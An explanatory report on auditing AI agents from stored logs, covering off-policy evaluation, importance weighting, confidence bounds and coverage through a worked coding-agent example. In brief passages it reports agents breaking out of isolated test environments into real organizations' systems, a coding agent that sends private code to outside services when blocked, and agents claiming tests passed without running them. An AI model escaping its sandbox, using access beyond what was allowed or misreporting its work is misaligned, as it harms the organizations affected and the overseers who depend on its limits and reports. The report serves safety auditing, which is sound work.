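# Can logged agent behavior support safety audits for risks nobody anticipated?

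## What would an audit of old agent logs have to show?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by repeatedly running a command, reading the result and choosing the next command. Companies that build or use agents commonly log each run. According to *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log can contain prompts and instructions, the model's responses and written reasoning, its calls to outside tools, the tools' outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Collections of these logs can be large. For *TraceDance* (2026), a system that builds behavior tests from records of real use, researchers gathered 75,076 sessions of the coding agent Claude Code and 177,481 of another agent, OpenClaw.

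Sometimes a company learns what to look for in its agent logs only after the runs are over. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching stored runs of its own models for anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three cases, the earliest from April, in which a Claude model had gained access to a real organization's systems during a test.

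An auditor might use old logs to list incidents. A more ambitious auditor would want to conclude that an agent meets the new standard, perhaps even an agent that did not produce the logs. Whether the logs can support that conclusion depends on exactly what the auditor means by it.

### A coding agent that gets stuck

A company has logs of 10,000 sessions of a coding agent. In 10 percent of sessions, something blocks the agent, such as network settings that stop it from installing a package it needs. It usually gives up or asks for help, but in 5 percent of the blocked sessions it uses an outside service to finish the task. That makes 10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 50 sessions. Nobody paid attention to them at the time. Months later, the company writes a rule against sending private code to outside services, and 10 of the 50 sessions are harmful under that rule. By then, a new agent is ready to replace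 the old one. It is blocked just as often, but it uses the outside service in 50 percent of the blocked sessions.

An agent's *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it chooses its next action based on what it has seen. The *logging policy* is the policy of the old agent, which produced the data. The *target policy* is the one the auditor wants to judge, and it may be the new agent's or the old agent's. A *state* is the situation in which the agent chooses (here "blocked" or "not blocked"), and an *action* is what it does there. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states, actions and outcomes in one run.

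A *cost function* measures harm by scoring each step or each run, in the simplest case with 1 for harm and 0 for none. Research on safe decision-making usually pairs a cost function with a limit on its average, and *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) defines every constraint as such a pair. A *later criterion* is such a pair, written after the data were collected. Suppose the company sets its limit at harm in 0.5 percent of sessions.

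The standard model for all this is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each starting state and, for every pair of state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. "Markov" means that this distribution depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. (For a real coding agent that holds only if the "state" includes everything in the session so far that still matters, so the two-state version is a toy.) Any policy running in such a process has an *occupancy*, the share of its time that it spends in each pair of state and action. Write d(s, a) for the occupancy of state s and action a, and c(s, a) for the average cost there. Then

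expected cost per step = Σ d(s, a) × c(s, a),

where the sum runs over all pairs. For a session of fixed length, multiply by the number of steps. The toy case has one decision per session, so the arithmetic fits in a small table.

| State and action | Occupancy, old agent | Occupancy, new agent | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked, turns to outside service | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Blocked, does something else | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0 |
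| Not blocked | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| **Expected cost per session** | **0.001** | **0.01** | |

Ten of the 50 sessions were harmful, which gives a harm rate of 0.2. At that rate, the old agent causes harm in 0.1 percent of sessions, which is within the limit, while the new agent causes harm in 1 percent, which exceeds it. The new agent's figure assumes that its uses of the outside service would be harmful as often as the old agent's were, and an auditor would have to defend that assumption.

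In the formula, the agent and its surroundings determine d, and the criterion determines c, so changing c afterwards doesn't change d. One occupancy can also serve several criteria at once. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*, compute multiple safety signals from the same occupancy, each with its own threshold. An audit for a risk that nobody anticipated therefore seems possible in principle, provided the logs are informative about the relevant pairs of state and action.

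### What a certificate promises

The estimate of 0.1 percent is uncertain, since another 10,000 sessions of the same agent might have contained 6 harmful ones, or 15. A *certificate* is a statement, correct with a stated probability, that a policy's expected cost is below a limit. If the old agent's sessions are independent and come from the same conditions, the standard exact calculation for a proportion gives an upper bound of about 0.17 percent at 95 percent confidence, well under the limit of 0.5 percent.

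Certifying an agent other than the recorded one is harder, and work on it goes back to *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015). The paper's method takes a confidence level and trajectories from one or more policies, and returns a lower bound on how well a different policy would perform. The motivating application was website advertising, where trying out a bad policy can lose money. If the method is applied to a cost instead of a reward, it gives an upper bound on that cost.

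*The Certification Exponent* (Wang, 2026) gives a strict definition of a sound rule for deciding whether to replace a deployed policy with a new one. A certification rule is sound at level δ if, in every environment where the new policy is no improvement, the rule approves it with probability at most δ. For a cost limit, the same bound applies in every environment where the new policy exceeds the limit. Much of the difficulty comes from environments that the logs can't rule out because they differ from the true one only in situations the logs don't cover.

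The 95 percent figure means that, over many repetitions with fresh logs, the procedure would wrongly approve an agent at most 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that this particular agent has a 95 percent probability of being safe. The certificate also applies to an average, so one catastrophic session counts no more than one trivial breach unless the cost function gives it more weight.

### Three questions that look alike

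*Did the harm occur in the recorded runs?* This question is only about those runs, so an auditor who reads all 10,000 sessions without error gets the exact count, 10, without statistics. Answering it requires the complete logs of the runs and a search with high *recall*, the share of truly harmful runs that it finds. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deletes a database. Such events are rare, so people can check every alarm by hand, and the search should aim to miss as few cases as possible. Keyword searches can easily miss cases. When Dubois and colleagues looked for runs in which a model had refused a task, they first searched for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then found by reading that models had also refused in quite different words. One confirmed case is enough to show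 that the harm occurred, but ruling it out requires confidence about every run.

To estimate how often an agent causes a given harm, an auditor has to generalize from the logged sessions to others. The logs must therefore represent the conditions of use that the auditor cares about, and the labels must be accurate in both directions, because false alarms distort the rate as much as misses do. Kirgis and colleagues estimated such a rate using logs from τ-Bench Airline, a test in which agents handle simulated airline customers. They counted how often a customer talked the agent into a refund, credit or upgrade that company policy forbade, which the test's headline score does not report separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same score, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. The count came from 13 tasks in which the simulated customer had instructions to push,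 so an airline with few pushy customers should expect a lower rate.

*How often would a different agent cause it?* *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) divides the uses of data into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction, which means predicting what would have happened if the world had been different. A question about a replacement agent belongs in the last group, and more data of the same kind may not help answer it. In one of the paper's medical examples, an algorithm might use earlier hospitalization to accurately predict which heart-failure patients will die within five years, but that doesn't mean hospitals should stop admitting people. An analyst needs either causal knowledge or randomization to estimate the effect of a different course of action from records.

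Agent logs have one advantage over hospital records. If the old agent chose at random with known probabilities, its choices amount to a small randomized experiment. The auditor can then use importance weights to make the recorded sessions resemble the new agent's. To do this, the auditor needs both agents' probabilities for the recorded choices, the outcomes of the actions the new agent favors, and some reason to think the environment would respond to both agents in the same way.

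Where these are missing, somebody has to run the new agent. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, and the company warned that they were not a controlled comparison. To compare its models, it later built simulated tasks that recreated parts of the incidents. Anthropic reported that in one task, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The incident transcripts could not have provided the figure for the newer models because those models do not appear in them.

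Confusing these questions produces guarantees about the wrong thing. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), on choosing safe training data for agents, avoids this mistake. Its certificate bounds what the training set contains, and the paper states explicitly that this does not bound the trained policy's behavior.

### Finding a risk and certifying against it

A certificate needs a cost function and a limit, so nobody can certify an agent against a risk before someone identifies it. An auditor can read the logs in the hope of noticing unforeseen risks. Once someone has identified a risk, the auditor can separately test whether the agent stays within a limit.

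Noticing a pattern in agent logs is weaker evidence than it seems that the pattern is real. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, distinguish a failure case, a single example, from a failure mode, a pattern that predicts what the model will do. They tested earlier methods in which a language model searches for patterns in another model's behavior, and found that between 40 and 95 percent of the reported patterns were false. They then spent half of the budget on finding candidate patterns and the other half on testing them with new queries, and kept only the patterns with strong enough evidence. This reduced the share of false patterns to around their 10 percent target, but it also produced about 36 percent fewer true discoveries. The guarantee covers only the patterns on the final list, so a behavior that no one proposed as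 a candidate remains untested.

An auditor of old logs may have no new queries to make, but can still hold some records back. *TraceDance* set aside 10,000 sessions of each agent for spotting undesirable behaviors, such as claiming that tests had passed without running any, and built its benchmarks from the remaining sessions. The source of the criterion also matters. Anthropic's came from another company's disclosure, so its own transcripts are close to a fresh sample for that purpose. If a reviewer had written the criterion after finding ten alarming sessions, those sessions would be poor evidence of how common the problem is.

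### What the logs have to satisfy

To support a certificate against a later criterion, the logs must first cover the relevant behavior. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) uses the term "audit blind spots" for situations and actions that are common under the target policy but rare in the logs. In the toy case, the logs provide some coverage, though thin, because the old agent sometimes used the outside service.

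The logs must also contain the information needed to apply the criterion. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts on a rule: the agent complied, the agent violated it, or the record is insufficient to tell. The paper proves that if a field the rule depends on is missing from every relevant step, the record is always insufficient, however many events the log contains. Suppose the coding agent's log shows each call to the outside service but leaves out what the agent sent. Then all 50 sessions are undecidable, and the old agent's rate of harm in the log could be anything from 0 to 0.5 percent. Developers who cannot know the future rule can hedge by recording broadly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends keeping inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including plans the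 agent rejected.

Finally, there must be enough records of the right kind. Wang shows that the expected number of logged sessions a sound certificate needs is at least log(1/δ) divided by a constant that depends on the case. Raising confidence from 95 to 99.9 percent multiplies this minimum by only about 2.3. The constant is the bigger worry because it can be zero, in which case no number of sessions is enough. The company in the example has 10,000 sessions, but only 50 of them show what happens when an agent uses the outside service. If the old agent had never used the service, none would, and Li and colleagues point out that more logs from the same agent would not change that.

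## How can records of one agent be used to judge another?

Nobody has run the new coding agent yet, so before release the company can learn about it only from the old agent's 10,000 sessions. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data produced by one policy to estimate how another, the target policy, would perform. An auditor can reweight what the old agent did, predict the results of the new agent's actions, or combine the two.

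### Reweighting the old agent's choices

*Importance sampling* corrects for the fact that the two agents make the same choices at different rates. For each recorded choice, the auditor divides the new agent's probability of making it by the old agent's. The result is the *importance weight*. With one decision per session, the estimate of the new agent's expected cost is

(1/n) × Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × cᵢ,

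where n is the number of sessions, xᵢ is the situation in session i, aᵢ is what the old agent did there, cᵢ is the cost, μ is the old agent's policy and π is the new agent's.

In blocked sessions, the new agent turns to the outside service with probability 0.5 and the old agent with probability 0.05, so each of the 50 sessions in which the old agent did so gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10. The other blocked sessions get a weight of 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53, and the unblocked ones get 1, but none of these sessions were harmful, so they add nothing to the sum. The ten harmful sessions each have a weight of 10, so the new agent's estimated rate of harmful sessions is 10 × 10 / 10,000 = 1 percent. This matches the result from the occupancies and is ten times the old agent's rate.

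This estimate is *unbiased*, which means that over many repetitions with fresh logs it averages out to the true value. Agarwal and Kakade (2019), in *Off-policy Evaluation and Learning*, prove it in a few lines. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x and c(x, a) the average cost of action a there. The old agent produces the pair (x, a) with probability p(x) × μ(a | x), so the expected value of a weighted cost is

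Σ p(x) × μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × c(x, a) = Σ p(x) × π(a | x) × c(x, a).

The old agent's probabilities cancel, leaving the new agent's expected cost. They cancel only if μ(a | x) is above zero wherever π(a | x) is. The proof also assumes that p and c are the same for both agents.

Like the occupancies, the weights don't depend on the cost function, so the company can compute the weights before any rule exists and multiply them by new labels whenever a rule appears.

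The probabilities must be the ones the old agent used, given everything it saw. Suppose half of the 1,000 blocked sessions involve private code and half involve public code. The old agent used the outside service in 2 percent of the private ones (10 sessions, all harmful) and 8 percent of the public ones (40 sessions, none harmful). The log still contains 50 uses, 10 of them harmful, and the average rate of use is still 5 percent. Now suppose the new agent uses the service in half of the blocked sessions, whatever the code. Blocked sessions with private code make up 5 percent of all sessions, so the new agent causes harm in 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5 percent of all sessions. An auditor who knows only the average rate will use a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10 and estimate 1 percent. The correct weight for the harmful sessions is 0.5/0.02 = 25, which gives 2.5 percent.

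A developer can prevent this error by logging the probability of each choice when the agent makes it. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) proves that weights calculated from those recorded probabilities stay correct even if the old agent acted on information that the new agent doesn't have.

The 1 percent estimate has a standard error of about 0.32 percentage points. A session's weighted cost is 10 with probability 0.001 and otherwise 0, so its variance is 10² × 0.001 − 0.01² = 0.0999, and the standard error over 10,000 sessions is √(0.0999/10,000). If the company ran the new agent itself for 10,000 sessions, the standard error would be about 0.10 points. For this question, the old agent's 10,000 sessions therefore give about as precise an estimate as 1,000 sessions of the new agent would.

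### Sessions with many choices

Real sessions contain many choices, and a session's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. The probabilities of events in the environment, such as a package server responding, are the same for both agents and cancel out, so the auditor doesn't need to know them. The method also works without the Markov assumption. But its estimates are noisy, because the product of many ratios can be very large in a few sessions and close to zero in the rest.

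The per-step version leaves out the ratios for steps after a cost arises. If the agent leaks code at step 3 of 20, its choices at steps 4 to 20 didn't affect that leak, so the auditor multiplies the cost by the first three ratios only. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the expected value of the ratio at any step under the old agent is Σ μ(a | x) × π(a | x)/μ(a | x) = Σ π(a | x) = 1, so the later ratios would only add noise. The method helps only if reviewers can identify the step at which a cost arose. If they can only judge the session as a whole, the cost is assigned to the last step and multiplied by all the ratios.

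Another approach replaces the product with a single ratio per step, the new agent's occupancy of a state and action divided by the old agent's. Li and colleagues' audit method uses this ratio. In the toy case it is 0.05/0.005 = 10, the same as before. In longer sessions the results differ, because two sessions that reach the same state by different routes now get the same weight there. That removes much of the noise, but it makes the Markov assumption essential. If the state description omits something that matters later, the weights are wrong, and collecting more sessions won't correct them. The auditor also has to estimate the occupancies, because the old agent's log doesn't show how often the new agent would visit each state.

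### Predicting costs instead

An auditor can do without weights by learning what each action leads to. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, proposed *fitted Q evaluation*, which does not use the old agent's probabilities. Q(s, a) stands for the total future cost if an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the new policy. The method learns Q in rounds:

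1. Start with an arbitrary guess at Q.
2. For every recorded step, add the recorded cost to the current guess of what the new policy would incur from the next state onward. (A discount factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks the second part.)
3. Fit a function, such as a neural network, that predicts these sums from the state and the action. This is the new guess.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then average the final Q over the starting states, with the new policy choosing the first action.

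Each round extends the prediction one step further ahead, so one round is enough when each session has one decision. The fitted cost of using the outside service when blocked is 10/50 = 0.2, and 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.2 again gives 1 percent.

The method gives wrong estimates when the fitted function can't represent the true pattern of harm. Suppose the auditor's function predicts harm only from whether the session is blocked, ignoring what the agent did. Because 10 of 1,000 blocked sessions were harmful, it will predict a 0.01 probability of harm for every blocked session and estimate the new agent's harm rate at 0.1 percent. The true rate in the example is ten times higher, and adding a million more sessions would not correct the estimate.

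Le and colleagues bound the error of fitted Q evaluation, with a stated probability, by

[√γ / (1 − γ)^(3/2)] × [√β × (2m + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) × C / √(1 − γ)].

Here K is the number of rounds and C is the largest possible cost of a step. Reaching a sampling error of ε takes an amount of data roughly proportional to 1/ε². The factor β measures how far other policies could stray from the logged states and actions, and m measures how badly the chosen class of functions can fail to match the sums in step 2. More data reduce ε but not m. The paper notes that there is no general way to estimate m, and its final guarantee assumes that m is zero. With γ = 0.99, the first bracket is also about 1,000. The theorem explains when the method converges, but it doesn't give an auditor a useful certificate.

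Even so, the predictions can be much more accurate than weighting. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* compares fitted Q evaluation with per-step importance sampling and two methods that combine prediction and weighting for estimating a safety cost, using random subsets of 10 to 100 percent of the logs. Fitted Q evaluation did about as well as the best alternative in a small grid world. It was far more accurate than all three alternatives in a car-racing game whose states were raw images.

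Another option is to learn a model of the environment from the logs and run the new agent inside it, as *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) does. The model must be accurate in every situation the new agent reaches, and small errors can accumulate over a long simulated session. For a coding agent, the model would have to imitate package servers, file systems and users.

### Correcting a prediction with weights

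The *doubly robust* estimator starts from a prediction and uses importance weights only to correct its mistakes. Write ĉ(x, a) for the predicted cost of an action and ĉ(x, π) for the predicted cost averaged over the new agent's choices. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [ĉ(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ × (cᵢ − ĉ(xᵢ, aᵢ))],

where wᵢ is the importance weight. Take the faulty predictor from above, with its cost of 0.01 for every blocked session. Its prediction for the new agent is 0.1 percent. In the 50 sessions with the outside service, actual costs exceed predicted costs by 10 − 50 × 0.01 = 9.5 in total, which becomes 95 after weighting. In the other 950 blocked sessions they fall short by 9.5, which becomes 5 after weighting. The correction is (95 − 5)/10,000 = 0.9 percent, and the sum is 1 percent.

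Agarwal and Kakade show that the estimator is unbiased for any fixed predictor, however inaccurate, as long as the probabilities in the weights are right and the logs cover the new agent's choices. If both the probabilities and the predictor are wrong, the estimate is not guaranteed to be unbiased. They also recommend fitting the predictor on one half of the logs and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, so that no session is used to correct a predictor it helped train.

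A good predictor lowers the noise, though not always by much. If the predictor assigns the correct cost of 0.2 to using the service, their variance formula gives a standard error of 0.28 percentage points in the toy case, down from 0.32. Most of the uncertainty arises because some uses of the service are harmful and others aren't, and the predictor doesn't reduce the large weights on that part. The noise falls more when outcomes are more predictable. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applies the idea to sequences of decisions. Thomas and Brunskill extend that work in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* and report errors that are often orders of magnitude lower than those of earlier methods.

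### From an estimate to a certificate

An estimate of 1 percent doesn't certify anything until the auditor adds an upper bound. Several standard methods give a 95 percent upper bound for the coding agent, and they disagree considerably:

| Method | Upper bound on new agent's harm rate | Certifies a 2 percent limit? | Certifies a 1.2 percent limit? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal approximation | 1.5% | Yes | No |
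| Exact Poisson bound | 1.7% | Yes | No |
| Empirical Bernstein inequality | 2.7% | No | No |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 13.2% | No | No |

The normal approximation adds 1.645 standard errors to the estimate: 1 + 1.645 × 0.32 ≈ 1.5 percent. It assumes the average follows a bell curve, which is questionable with only ten harmful sessions. The Poisson bound instead uses the number of harmful sessions, which follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly because such sessions are rare and independent. At this confidence level, a count of 10 is compatible with an expected count of up to 16.96. Multiplying 16.96 by 10/10,000 gives 1.7 percent. This shortcut works only because every harmful session has the same weight.

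Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weighted costs, here 0 to 10, while the empirical Bernstein inequality also uses their observed variance. Both hold for any distribution within that range, including ones that are impossible in this example, and this generality makes their bounds looser.

The new agent may still meet a limit of 1.2 percent even though the logs can't certify it, because the best estimate of its rate is 1 percent. If the estimate stayed there, the company would need about 68,000 sessions to bring the normal bound down to 1.2 percent. However, the lower Poisson bound is 0.54 percent, which is above the company's actual limit of 0.5 percent, so the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the new agent breaks the rule too often.

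These bounds assume that conditions stay the same. Chandak and colleagues show how to allow for a limited change. The auditor assumes a maximum shift in the probability of a costly session and adds it to the upper bound. With a bound of 1.7 percent and a limit of 2 percent, the certificate holds for shifts of up to 0.3 percentage points. The auditor has to justify the assumed maximum from outside the logs.

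General-purpose bounds get much worse in longer sessions because of the weights. In their 2015 work on high-confidence evaluation, Thomas and colleagues used 100,000 runs of a simulated car that must climb a hill, each at most 20 steps long. Performance had to be between 0 and 1, and the weighted average was 0.191. The largest weighted value observed was around 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 on performance, and the empirical Bernstein inequality gave −129,703.

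Their remedy was to cap the weighted values at a threshold. Capping can only lower an average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true average. They used a twentieth of the data to choose the threshold and the rest to compute the bound, which was 0.154. In a simulator built from a large company's website data, 2 million runs were enough to show with 95 percent confidence that a new advertising policy would beat the old one. The true difference was small, with about 0.43 percent of advertisements clicked under the new policy and 0.38 percent under the old one.

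An auditor who wants an upper bound on harm can't cap the weighted costs, because that would hide the largest ones. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (2021) gets an upper bound by reversing the sign of the variables, applying the lower bound and reversing the sign again. The large values then can't be capped, so the bound depends on how large they could be. Alternatively, the auditor can define safety as 1 minus the cost and put a lower bound on that. When the logs lack some of the new agent's actions, this method errs in the safer direction, overestimating harm, because it counts the missing sessions as harmful. In the toy case, it also raises the empirical Bernstein bound from 2.7 to about 3.5 percent.

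Strict bounds can require a lot of data. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) found that the 2015 bound stayed near zero at every sample size tested, and estimated that a tight bound would require up to 10 million runs. Its own method did better by assuming that similar states and actions have similar values.

Many researchers therefore accept approximate bounds. They often use the *bootstrap*, drawing thousands of new datasets from the logged runs, with repeats allowed, and measuring how much the estimate varies among them. *Bootstrapping with Models* reports earlier findings that bootstrapping weighted results can reduce the data needed by about a factor of ten.

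The bootstrap is risky for rare harms. If none of the 50 outside-service sessions had been harmful, every bootstrap dataset would also contain no harm, and the upper bound would be exactly 0. The normal approximation would also give 0. The Poisson bound would be 0.3 percent, which is much more believable given only 50 sessions.

### When the same logs also choose the agent

So far we have assumed that the new agent was fixed before anyone looked at the logs. But a company might use the logs to estimate the harm from a hundred versions and pick the one with the lowest estimate. That version is probably good, but chance probably also lowered its estimate, so a bound on its harm computed from the same sessions will be too low.

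*Seldonian algorithms* solve this by splitting the data. The algorithms in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019) use one part to select a candidate policy and the other to test its safety. They return the candidate if the test shows with enough confidence that it satisfies the user's constraint, and otherwise return "no solution found". The user needs to know how to recognize harm in a record, for example by scoring a run −1 if harm occurred and 0 if it didn't, but doesn't need to know how any policy behaves.

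The paper tested this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, where a policy sets the insulin dose before meals and the harm is low blood sugar. A standard algorithm that chose the policy with the best estimated result often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with one to five months of data. Applied to old logs, the same kind of safety test can use a constraint that the user thought of after the logs were recorded.

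Le and colleagues went further and learned new policies from old logs under limits that the logged policy had not met. Their algorithm sets a penalty for each kind of violation and learns the best policy under those penalties. It then estimates the violations with fitted Q evaluation, raises the penalty wherever a limit is exceeded, and repeats. The final policy picks one of the learned policies at random for each run.

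In one experiment, an agent had to cross an 8 × 8 frozen lake without stepping into a hole. From 5,000 runs of a clumsy policy, the algorithm learned a new policy that reached the goal more often and kept falls within a limit of 0.1, roughly 75 percent of the clumsy policy's total. In the other experiment, the algorithm learned to drive a simulated race car from about 5,000 runs. It had separate limits on braking and on distance from the center of the lane, each 25 percent stricter than what a conventionally trained driver achieved. The policy broke the braking limit in early rounds but ended within both limits. A simpler method that added fixed penalties to the objective drove fast but didn't meet the limits acceptably.

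These results are encouraging for audits that use criteria chosen after the logs were recorded, because the researchers computed the new costs from existing records. But the results don't certify that a policy is safe, because the algorithm learns and evaluates on the same logs and compares its estimates with the limits without a confidence margin. The researchers confirmed that the policies were safe by running them, which is the step an audit of old logs is supposed to replace.

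Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, did separate training runs from test runs, and examined whether an approximate test could detect when a learned policy outperformed the logged one. On the same hill-climbing task, with bootstrap bounds, a version of importance sampling missed the improvement from every learning method that produced one, while a learned model of the environment and a doubly robust estimator both detected it. This shows that the latter two have more power to approve good policies, but not how often they would approve bad ones. The researchers call bootstrapping only "semi-safe".

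Splitting the data has a drawback too, because each part is smaller. Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, avoid splitting by limiting how much any single record can influence the choice of policy, then correcting the bounds for the influence that remains. On data from an experiment with text-message notifications, their method detected up to 300 percent more policies that met all the guarantees than other approaches. It applies to single decisions, not to long sessions.

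### Criteria that are not averages

So far we have considered expected harm, but a company may care less about the average leak than about the worst ones. If nine of the ten harmful sessions leaked one file each and the tenth leaked 1,000, the company may care most about the tenth. One criterion that reflects this is *conditional value at risk*, the average harm in the worst sessions, say the worst 1 percent.

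Multiplying each cost by its weight doesn't help here. It gives the right mean, but the large leak becomes 10,000 files, a number that no session leaked. Chandak and colleagues apply the weights to the sessions instead of to the costs. For any number v, they estimate the probability that the new agent's total cost is at most v as

F(v) = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × 1[Gᵢ ≤ v],

where Gᵢ is the total cost of session i and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For each v this is an ordinary importance-sampling estimate of an average. Together, the values of F describe the whole distribution, and the auditor can read off the median, the variance or the tail.

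In the example, the ten harmful sessions have a combined weight of 100 out of 10,000, so they make up the new agent's worst 1 percent. They leaked an average of 1,009/10, or about 101 files. The old agent's worst 1 percent is 100 sessions, 90 of which leaked nothing, so the average is about 10 files. The new agent's average depends almost entirely on one session. By the Poisson method, the rate of 1,000-file leaks is an estimated 0.1 percent but could be as high as 0.47 percent.

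To get guarantees, Chandak and colleagues bound F at several points, dividing the permitted error among them. Since F can only rise, these bounds define a band that contains the whole curve with the stated probability. The auditor then looks for the worst curve in the band. The resulting bounds on the median and the tail hold at once, so the auditor may choose between them after seeing the data. For the tail, the worst curve puts all the remaining probability on the largest possible leak, so the auditor must know how large a leak could be.

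In experiments with an insulin simulator, a recommendation system and a grid world, the resulting bounds on the mean were about as tight as bounds designed for the mean alone. Bounds on the variance and the tail needed more data than bounds on the median. The method is "universal" in that it covers any summary of one score, but if the later criterion uses a different score, the auditor has to compute a new F.

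Some criteria that don't look like averages can be rewritten as averages. For example, a rule might allow at most 10 percent of uses of the outside service to be harmful. This limit on a ratio is met exactly when the average of (harm − 0.1 × use) is zero or less, where harm and use are each 1 or 0 for a session. The old agent's average is 0.001 − 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005, so it breaks the rule.

The most important criterion for safety is probably whether harm ever happens in a run. If an agent leaks code at steps 3, 5 and 9, adding up the costs gives 3, but this criterion should count the run once. Adding a flag to the state that starts at 0 and switches permanently to 1 after the first leak fixes this. The cost is then 1 for a leak when the flag is 0, and 0 otherwise. The total for a run is 1 if harm ever happened and 0 if it didn't, so its average is the probability of harm. The frozen lake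 needed no flag because falling into a hole ended the run.

With the flag in the state, this can be scored one step at a time, so fitted Q evaluation and occupancy ratios can handle it. Per-step importance sampling also benefits because it can ignore everything after the first leak. But the flag depends on what counts as harm, so nobody can add it to the logs until that criterion exists. To reconstruct it later, a company needs trajectories with their steps in order, not just totals of how often its agent visited each state and took each action.

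## What must the logs have covered?

Every estimate of the new coding agent's harm rate so far has relied on 50 sessions in which the old agent used the outside service when blocked. Suppose instead that the old agent gave up or asked for help in all 1,000 blocked sessions. The new agent will still use the service in half of its blocked sessions, or 5 percent of all its sessions.

### Two worlds with the same logs

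Suppose using the service never causes harm in a harmless world and always causes harm in a harmful one, and nothing else either agent does is harmful. The new agent's harm rate is 0 in the harmless world and 5 percent in the harmful one. The old agent never used the service, so its logs are equally likely in both worlds. An auditor therefore cannot determine from those logs which world is real, and the true rate could also be anywhere between 0 and 5 percent.

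This rules out a useful certificate. The company's limit is 0.5 percent, so a rule that is sound at 95 percent confidence can approve the new agent in the harmful world at most 5 percent of the time. Because the logs look the same in the harmless world, the rule also approves the agent at most 5 percent of the time there, even though the agent is safe. Logging ten million more sessions of the old agent would not change this, because those logs would also look the same in both worlds.

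Importance sampling can hide the problem. None of the logged sessions is harmful, so the weighted estimate is 0. However, the average weight is 0.95 when it should be 1, because the 9,000 unblocked sessions have a weight of 1 and the 1,000 blocked sessions have a weight of 0.5/1 = 0.5. The missing 0.05 is the share of the new agent's sessions that the logs can't represent. Some estimators divide by the sum of the weights to reduce noise, which hides this shortfall.

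Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, built an evaluator that returns no value for a policy when the logs don't cover the tools that policy relies on. In simulated office tasks with eleven tools, Li set the logging probability of three tools to zero, so the logs contained no uses of them. In all five runs, the evaluator returned no value for the policies that relied on those tools, even though the policies had permission to use them.

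An action can also be missing from the logs by chance. If the old agent had a 0.1 percent chance of using the service in each blocked session, about a third of samples of 1,000 such sessions would include no uses, though a larger sample would eventually include one. To tell whether the probability was small or zero, the auditor needs the probabilities of the actions the agent didn't choose. Li's logger recorded the probability of every available action.

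### Measuring coverage

At a minimum, the old agent must have had some chance of reaching every state and taking every action that the new agent would. This requirement is called *support*. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls it "positivity" and lists it among the assumptions that make it possible to determine a policy's value from another policy's data.

The original example, with its 50 uses of the service, has support. To measure how good the coverage is, an auditor can compare the two agents' occupancies:

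| Type of session | Old agent | New agent | New / old | New² / old |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocked, turns to outside service | 0.005 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Blocked, does something else | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Not blocked | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| **Summary** | | | **Largest: 10** | **Sum: 1.43** |

The largest ratio is called the *concentrability coefficient*. The sum in the last column is the ratio averaged over the new agent's own sessions, and it is 1 when the two agents behave identically. According to *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), this average gives a tighter description of coverage than the largest ratio does, and it matches the chi-squared divergence up to a constant. The chi-squared divergence is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ.

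For the rule about private code, the logs were only as informative as 1,000 sessions of the new agent, because all the harm under that rule occurs in the type of session with a ratio of 10. Dividing 10,000 by the average of 1.43 gives an "effective sample size" of about 7,000 sessions, which overstates how informative the logs were for that rule.

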